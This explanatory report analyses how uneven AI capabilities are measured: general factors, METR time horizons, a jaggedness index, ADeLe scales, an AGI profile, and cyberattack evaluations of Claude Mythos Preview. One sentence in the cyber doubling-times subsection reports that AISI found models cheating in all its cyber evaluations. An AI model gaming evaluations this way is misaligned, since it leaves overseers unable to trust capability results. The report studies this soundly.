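Domain-specific indices would still show a jump by one model. If a new model's log-odds on the mathematics test were 3 higher than its general index predicted, its mathematics index would be 3 / 0.3 = 10 points above its general one. These indices can therefore help identify a lopsided release, or a family of models that moves from weak to strong in one field, but they cannot show whether models as a whole have improved more at mathematics than at law since GPT-4.

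### From a large factor to a single ability

A large general factor means that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it does not identify the cause. Krakauer borrows a distinction from psychology between the general factor, a statistical summary of scores, and general intelligence, something in the mind that produces them. In 1916 the psychologist Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any single general ability if they draw on overlapping sets of many smaller abilities.

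A general factor can look misleadingly large when a study includes models of very different ages. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find high correlations between tests. Suppose the five models in the invented table had all appeared in the same month, with averages of 45, 47.5, 50, 52.5 and 55, and each kept the same strengths and weaknesses relative to its average. Because the averages would be closer together, the general component's share would fall from 90% to 36%, and the contrast between programming and mathematics would become the larger component, at 58%.

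To correct for the models' age, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. The first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, but remained significant, while no second component was. Progress over time had therefore inflated the factor but did not explain all of it. Models that were ahead of the trend in one field tended to be ahead of it in the others.

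Krakauer also compared periods, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. The evidence for the drop from 80% to 64% is very weak, because parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four tests. Saturation could also have contributed to the decline. GPT-4 was already near the ceiling on GSM8K, one of the four tests, and when the best models all score near the ceiling, small chance differences make up more of the variation.

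Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between abilities is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation must be about −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with the programming test HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that harder reasoning and routine execution are partly separate.

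Model size may also explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the rank correlation between this factor and the number of parameters was 0.62. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size, a problem that studies of people do not have. He built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, along with measurement error, influence the scores. This model fitted results from a large leaderboard of open models better than an ordinary factor model did, and the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on size and principal components.

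Kearns's result is consistent with a single ability that larger models have more of, but also with many separate abilities that all improve with size. A factor that mostly tracks size is therefore poor evidence for either explanation. The same problem arises with money and effort, because a developer that spends more on several unrelated training programmes will usually raise all the scores.

The *ADELE technical blog* objects to the use of factor analysis on AI models. It argues that the method works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, and that neither condition holds for AI. New models constantly replace old ones, and Burnham's data, according to the blog, consisted mostly of reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

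They also point out that the method cannot detect an ability that all the models have, or that none of them has, because it only analyses differences between models. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, even the best model scored close to zero in March 2026, so the test would have added almost nothing to a factor analysis. By September the leading models were more than 30 points apart, and the same test could have revealed a new dimension.

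The objection helps explain why researchers disagree about the number of factors. The ADeLe Team cites one study that found three, another that found one, and Burnham's, which found two. For a fixed group of models and tests, the general factor is still a good summary and often a good predictor, but it is a mistake to treat it as a permanent property of language models.

### What would separate the explanations

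Burnham proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill. The test would be more convincing if the models were similar in age and size, since differences in either can make scores on different benchmarks rise together. Researchers would record each model's predicted score, based on its general index, before running the test. If one ability governs performance, the results should match the predictions about as closely as they do on familiar benchmarks. The match should be much weaker if developers invest in each skill separately.

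Choosing the benchmark fairly would be difficult. Burnham suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would make unusual skills look more separate than they are. In his own data, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, had a weight of 0.26 on the first component, about the same as much better-known tests. This is slight evidence that unusual skills are not so separate. But the models in his data were not all of the same age, so part of this agreement may come from general progress over time.

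Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to such a test by adapting three tasks that psychologists use with people. In one, the model completes a grid of patterns. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across 10 multimodal models, the combined score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the single-ability explanation predicts.

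The picture version of the pattern task was an exception. Its correlation with the general average was only 0.09, although its correlation with ARC-AGI-2 was 0.87 among the six models with results on both. This could reflect a separate ability to reason about images, which would fit models' uneven performance on clocks and other pictures. The sample is too small to be confident, because with 10 models a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.7.

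Developers could get stronger evidence from training experiments than from comparing finished models. A developer could take two copies of a frontier model, give one extensive extra training in mathematics, and test both in fields that training did not cover. The experiments on Qwen and Gemma did something similar with much smaller models, and their mixed results would be hard to explain if mathematics training simply raised one general ability.

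## Measuring unevenness against human performance

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models only with each other. It can show that Claude models do worse in mathematics than their general level implies, but not whether they do worse in mathematics than people. Anyone deciding which tasks to give a model also needs the comparison with people.

Measuring jaggedness, or unevenness by human standards, requires a common unit for tasks as different as reading a clock and proving a theorem. METR uses how long a task takes people, and Google DeepMind uses the spread of human scores. Other researchers rate the demands of each task or score models on a list of human abilities.

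### Time horizons in different domains

METR first measured time horizons, the task length at which models succeed half the time, on software and research work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields, using published results from existing benchmarks.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. With its correction for guessing, the formula can be written as

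chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h / t)),

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person and c is the chance of guessing the answer. The symbol σ again stands for the logistic function. The slope β measures how strongly human time affects success, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's own tasks.

If tasks cannot be solved by guessing, c is zero. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 would then complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

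On multiple-choice questions with four options, c is 0.25. The same model would answer 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of one-hour questions correctly. An evaluator who ignored guessing would estimate a horizon of about 108 minutes instead of 60. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, METR sets c at 1/1000.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. Some of the human times are also rough. For the MATH benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For computer use, METR divided the length of each human demonstration by the human success rate of 72%, so a two-minute demonstration counts as about 2.8 minutes.

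The table gives the results for the best systems of early 2025.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in mathematics would therefore have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes when operating a computer from screenshots. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. That fits the doubling times, because a fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

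Poor tools may explain part of the gap. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. But clicking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

This large gap is not strong evidence for separate abilities, because a single ability would also produce it if computer use were harder for models. Horizons in science, software and computer use also grew at roughly similar rates, which is consistent with a single ability.

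The slow growth in self-driving does little to answer that question, because Tesla's software is a different system from the language models. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. If a car averages 100 minutes between interventions, and they are equally likely at any moment, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/100). The chance falls to 50% at 100 × ln 2, or about 69 minutes. The data came from surveys and tracking apps. METR thought Waymo, another self-driving company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the figures needed for a comparison. The 20-month doubling time is therefore an estimate for Tesla's software only.

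### Why video length failed as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 on it, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, failed this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups were 1 and 45 minutes, the slope was only about 0.14. By METR's extrapolation, its accuracy would not fall below 50% until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes. That is almost 17 hours, an absurd estimate of how much human work the model could do.

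METR used video length in place of human working time, although a person can skip through a long video and answer quickly. Answering a question may also require only a few moments of the video, however long it is. A longer programming task, by contrast, usually has more steps at which a model can fail.

METR checked whether long irrelevant passages were hiding a relationship between the length of the relevant passages and the success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which gives the length of the passages needed to answer each of its 3,000 questions. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

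Similarly, o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, did not depend significantly on how much the client had paid. In 2026, one of the researchers behind the time horizon work still could not explain this.

### METR's position in 2026

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) restates the 2025 result that horizons are similar in software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. The post adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

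Newer results suggest that computer use still lags behind software work. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed at most 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. With METR's usual slope, that success rate implies a horizon of no more than about 12 minutes. On its own tasks, which are mostly software-related, METR estimated a horizon of almost five hours for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose because OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every checkpoint and may have a different slope.

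METR's estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting an error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Uncertainty of this size matters when ranking two leading models, but a 20% correction is small compared with a forty-fold difference between domains.

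The tests' upper limit is a bigger problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks. If a model's time horizon on software tasks exceeds 16 hours, METR can no longer measure the gap between the model's strongest field and its weaker ones.

The choice of domains also affects how uneven capabilities appear. Epoch AI cites a calculation that gave chess programs of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, though the calculation relied on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time. METR has few benchmarks with short time horizons. It also suspects that benchmark designers favour fields where progress is likely soon, which would make fields with slow progress look rarer than they are.

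Two domains with equal horizons can still differ in reliability. If a model has a 60-minute horizon in both, but the slope is 0.6 in one and 1.2 in the other, the length of task it completes 80% of the time is about 12 minutes in the first and 27 minutes in the second. METR estimates that to measure performance at 99% reliability, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than it has.

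### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Time is a poor unit for some tasks, such as recognising a pattern at a glance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the distribution of human scores instead. Morris and most of her co-authors work at Google DeepMind on how people use and govern AI, and they intend the method for users and policymakers as well as researchers.

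For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person in the comparison group. They then limit it to a range from −C to C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ)),

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ here is the human standard deviation. With C set at 3, a score ten standard deviations above the average counts as 3, so one extreme result cannot dominate.

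The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

J = √[(1 / N) × Σ(z′ − average z′)²],

where N is the number of tasks. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. A uniformly poor model can therefore get zero.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The human average on AIME 2025, the mathematics test, was 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, the visual reasoning test, it was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

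| Model | Mathematics score | Mathematics z | Puzzle score | Puzzle z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50 when calculated from unrounded z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The index fell by about 0.60, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini's capabilities becoming smoother.

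The mathematics test's ceiling undermines that interpretation. A perfect score of 15 gives a z of only

(15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99 in mathematics, so no later model could gain more than about 0.51 there, however much it improved. On the puzzles, the maximum z was 1.57, so a later model could gain up to 2.59. The index was therefore much more likely to fall than to rise, even if mathematical ability had grown faster.

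The gains on the puzzles and in mathematics look much more similar in log-odds than in z-scores. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the z-score rose five times as much on the puzzles as in mathematics, while the log-odds rose about 1.5 times as much (1.46 compared with 0.95).

The index would not register any progress after a model had perfect scores on both tests. Its value would stay at (2.50 − 1.57) / 2, or about 0.47, whether the model could just manage contest problems or could settle open research questions. The limit at C = 3 has no effect here, because even perfect scores on both tests leave a model below it.

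The result also depends on which people a model is compared with, as GPT-4's bar exam percentile did. AIME candidates are strong mathematics students. If the comparison group were instead ordinary adults who scored so low that both models reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the puzzle scores stayed the same, J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would look considerably more jagged even though their answers had not changed.

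A single index also does not show where a model is strong. A model with the opposite profile, weak at mathematics and strong at puzzles, could have the same J of 1.50, so the full list of z-scores is more useful than the index alone.

Morris and colleagues call the example illustrative, do not endorse the two benchmarks as a measure of jaggedness, and leave proper estimates to later research. The formula may work well with many difficult tests and suitable human samples, but the published figures are not evidence that Gemini's performance became more even.

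### ADeLe's scales of task demands

A profile shows how uneven a model's abilities are and which ones it lacks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by measuring what tasks demand. Their test collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks.

Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a person takes to answer it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

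For example, in one puzzle the solver must predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues wrote a description of each level, with examples, and used GPT-4o to rate the questions. On a sample of questions, its ratings closely matched those that five people agreed on together.

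To measure an ability, they take the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

This score depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. If testers added enough copies of the level-5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would stay the same. Unlike an ECI score, the ability score would also stay the same if testers added new models to the comparison.

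Among the models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds. Making a pretrained model larger may therefore improve different abilities than training it to reason better. But the study compared finished models, so it could not isolate the cause as well as a controlled training experiment could.

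ADeLe can also predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model, using the demands of the questions and the model's past results. They score each predictor by how often it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The ADeLe Team reports that the predictor for GPT-4o scored 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.851 on tasks absent from the predictor's training. Averaged over all 15 models, the scores were about 0.82 and 0.80. The small drop is encouraging because predictions from many other methods get much worse on unfamiliar tasks. However, ADeLe cannot predict a new model's jump in advance, since each predictor needs results from that model.

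The ratings also show a problem with labelling jumps by subject. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those that the questions adequately measured. For any one benchmark, at most 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and for the LSAT none were. A higher score on a law test may therefore come from better reading or attention rather than better legal knowledge.

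ADeLe's link to human performance is less direct than METR's. People helped to define and check the levels, but level 4 in logic is not necessarily as rare among people as level 4 in social understanding. A model with the same level in every ability could therefore still be uneven by human standards.

The first version covers only text, has few hard questions on spatial or social reasoning, and predates the best agents of 2026. The scales have no upper limit, but none of the available questions is above level 5. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a 2026 forum post, extends the profiles to 21 models and estimates some abilities beyond that level from the shape of the curve, not from observed success at harder tasks.

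### A ten-domain profile based on human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of human test results. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

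| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 30-point rise was spread unevenly across seven domains, and three others did not change. Reasoning and mathematics together accounted for 13 points. Vision and hearing added another 10, so a text-only comparison would have excluded a third of the gain.

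If we apply the standard deviation formula from the jaggedness index to these domain scores, unevenness rises from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. The score for storing new memories stays at zero while other scores rise, which keeps the spread wide. In Google DeepMind's example, unevenness fell. The two results cover different models and use different units, but they show how much a claim that AI is becoming less uneven depends on the tasks measured.

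The total hides that zero because, as Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters*, equal weights let strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of another. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still earns 9 points from the two domains, though it can't retain what it learns between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to the simple average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. That would show that an ability is missing but hide all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the ten separate scores are again the better guide.

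The profile's ceiling is too low for some purposes. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a model that solves research problems could not score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure abilities that many educated people have, not specialist knowledge or the best performance of any expert. They also say that their score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. A large improvement in legal research or cyberattacks might barely affect the score.

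### Adding people to a multidimensional index

The four-axis extension of the ECI, a forum proposal from August 2026, estimates abilities from benchmark results and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Its axes are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

By the proposal's estimates, the best models had probably passed every human group on the science axis. They were near the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks and still below experts in abstract reasoning. The proposal cautions that the science tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. The analysis predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95% on one of the main puzzle tests, so the finding on abstract reasoning is probably out of date.

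The data are also sparse, with scores for only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, so the exact positions are weak evidence.

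### Which gains each method would detect

To show how the methods differ, the table applies them in their published forms to two hypothetical improvements. In the first, a model advances from olympiad mathematics to research mathematics. In the second, it becomes much better at handling a long legal matter.

| Method | Gain in research mathematics | Gain in long legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Visible if the test includes long problems with human times | Visible only if lawyers first provide times for legal tasks |
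| Jaggedness index | Hidden if AIME is the mathematics test | Visible only with scores from a suitable group of lawyers |
| ADeLe | Uncertain beyond level 5 | Largely hidden, because its questions are short |
| Ten-domain profile | Hidden once mathematics reaches 10 points | Largely hidden, because it excludes specialist skills |
| Four-axis index | Visible, but mixed with scientific knowledge | No separate axis for law |

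ADeLe is the most useful of these for explaining why a model fails at a particular kind of question. The ten-domain profile is better at revealing a basic human ability that a model lacks. Neither is good for measuring a model's progress once it far exceeds human experts in one field.

Time horizons are better suited to that purpose, because they have no fixed maximum and use a unit that means the same in law as in mathematics. They still require enough long tasks and reliable human times, which are expensive to collect. For most of the longer tasks in METR's collection, the human times are estimated rather than measured.

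## Cyberattack and biology capability in the same general models

Mismeasuring a model's ability to attack computer networks or to help someone make a biological weapon could do serious harm, while mismeasuring its mathematical ability usually does little. Developers and governments therefore test frontier models separately for cyberattack and biology capability. The results are also evidence about the three explanations. If one underlying ability governs a model's performance, a general improvement should raise its cyber and biology abilities together, and the danger from both should grow at a similar pace.

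The main cybersecurity example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links that decision to concerns about the model's abilities in high-risk domains, particularly cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected companies and software developers access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

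### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its shorter tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

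These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation that also runs industrial equipment.

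AISI tested Mythos Preview twice. Its April report covered an early version, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, covered a newer one. The table gives the results.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | never |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 | never |
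| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | shown only on a chart | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 attempts |

A model completes a range only if it carries out every step, so a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in completions. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. Raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would then double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. The average number of steps completed, which gives partial credit, also rose considerably from Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the whole jump.

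The rise from three completions to six could be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, make a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that an updated version of the same model can change estimates of what frontier models can do, even without a new release.

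The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with a higher limit.

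### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a method like METR's. It focuses on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the usual 50% horizon. In AISI's setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

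Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizons of the two newest models are much less certain, because those models solved nearly everything in the test. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI therefore had no tasks long enough to show where the models' success rates fall to 80%. Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could solve only 80% of all possible tasks of that length, it would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of being able to solve all six that AISI chose.

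The human times are also imperfect, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few measured times for the longest tasks.

In this test, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In later work on computing budgets, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A doubling time therefore describes models under a particular budget. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

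Cyber time horizons grew at almost the same pace as software time horizons. AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's results and calculated that the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Both figures are within the range AISI found for cyber when it left out one model at a time. This suggests that cyber ability has been rising along with programming ability, and that developers who improve a model's programming should expect it to get better at attacking computers. Attacking software is largely a programming task, however, so the similar pace does not show that cyber ability rises with every other ability.

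### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in a piece of software and then develop an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the software do something it should not. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but the evidence about finding weaknesses is mixed.

The public record of software flaws seems to show a large advance in finding them. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

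However, spending on the search for flaws also rose sharply. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI started its own programme. More searching can find more flaws even if the model has not improved, so the number found would measure the model's ability only if the amount of searching had stayed the same.

The code library curl is a harder test because people and several AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. Mythos Preview may still be better at searching, because this is only one project and earlier searches had left little to find. The result suggests that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities.

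Mythos Preview seems to be better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws are serious. Those gains matter in practice because a person has to check each report. They come partly from the model's skill at exploiting flaws, since exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, but it was a Glasswing partner with free credits, so it was not a neutral judge.

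Even within cybersecurity, Mythos Preview improved more at some tasks than at others. A reported jump in a model's "cyber ability" may include a large gain in exploiting flaws and a much smaller gain in finding them.

### The Cyber ECI

To measure the size of the jump, Epoch AI built a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI could not just select the relevant ones, as it does for mathematics. It added cyber benchmarks to the general collection, re-estimated every benchmark's difficulty and slope, and calculated each model's ability from its cyber results alone. The June 2026 analysis used about 15 cyber benchmarks, and the index now includes 34.

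In June, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at the central estimate for GPT-5.5, so the difference between the two may be smaller than the roughly 4 months between their central estimates.

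The index helped to resolve an argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at all. Epoch AI found two sources of confusion:

- Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI treats the newer version in AISI's May tests as the one that partners received.
- Many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. Newer tests with more room at the top showed larger gaps.

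General models scored very differently on an unsaturated test of complete cyberattacks run by the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, the later Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Those two may have been less capable overall, and the test gives no credit for partial success.

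The cyber scores that go into the index are not all calculated the same way. Some benchmarks count only a model's first attempt, while others count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. On one collection of 898 vulnerabilities, the designers thought that only 60% to 70% could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploited 39% of them would receive 60%. Epoch AI reports that its results do not change much if the maximum is set anywhere above 50%.

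Telling whether a model's jump in cybersecurity was specific to that field requires its general index as well as its cyber index. Epoch AI estimates that the general frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 8 points every 7 months. If Mythos Preview's general index were also 8 points above its trend, the cyber gain would look like part of a broad improvement. If its general index were on trend, most of the cyber gain would have come from something narrower, such as better programming.

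Epoch AI names the early version of Mythos Preview as an example of a model with a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. This can happen because cyber results do not count towards the four benchmarks that Epoch AI requires for a general score. When the writer Benjamin Todd examined the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not released an official general score for any version of Mythos, so people who argued about the source of the cyber jump had to use substitutes.

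### General improvement or training for cyber

Anthropic attributes the jump to general improvement. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. They say the abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at repairing flaws.

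This statement is close to what the single-ability explanation predicts, and it comes from people who know how Anthropic trained the model. But nobody outside the company can check it, because Anthropic has not published the training data. The statement is also compatible with separate abilities, since code is one of the three causes listed and Anthropic is known for concentrating on programming. Heavy training in programming could improve the model in a related field such as cybersecurity without making it much better at law or biology. In the Qwen and Gemma experiments, training on one subject often helped in some other subjects but not in the rest.

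Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about language models, doubted that Mythos was a large general advance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to METR's estimate of Mythos's time horizon on software tasks, which had alarmed many readers. He accepted that Mythos was much better at programming than earlier models, but wrote that it was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure. He thought the techniques behind the gain probably worked best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where formal methods can check an answer, and that some of the recent progress came from tools around the model.

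Marcus took his claim about the trend from a graph by Ramez Naam, a technology writer, because there was no official score. Anthropic had published results on its own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks, some of them private. According to a reader's comment on Todd's article, Naam had converted those results to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

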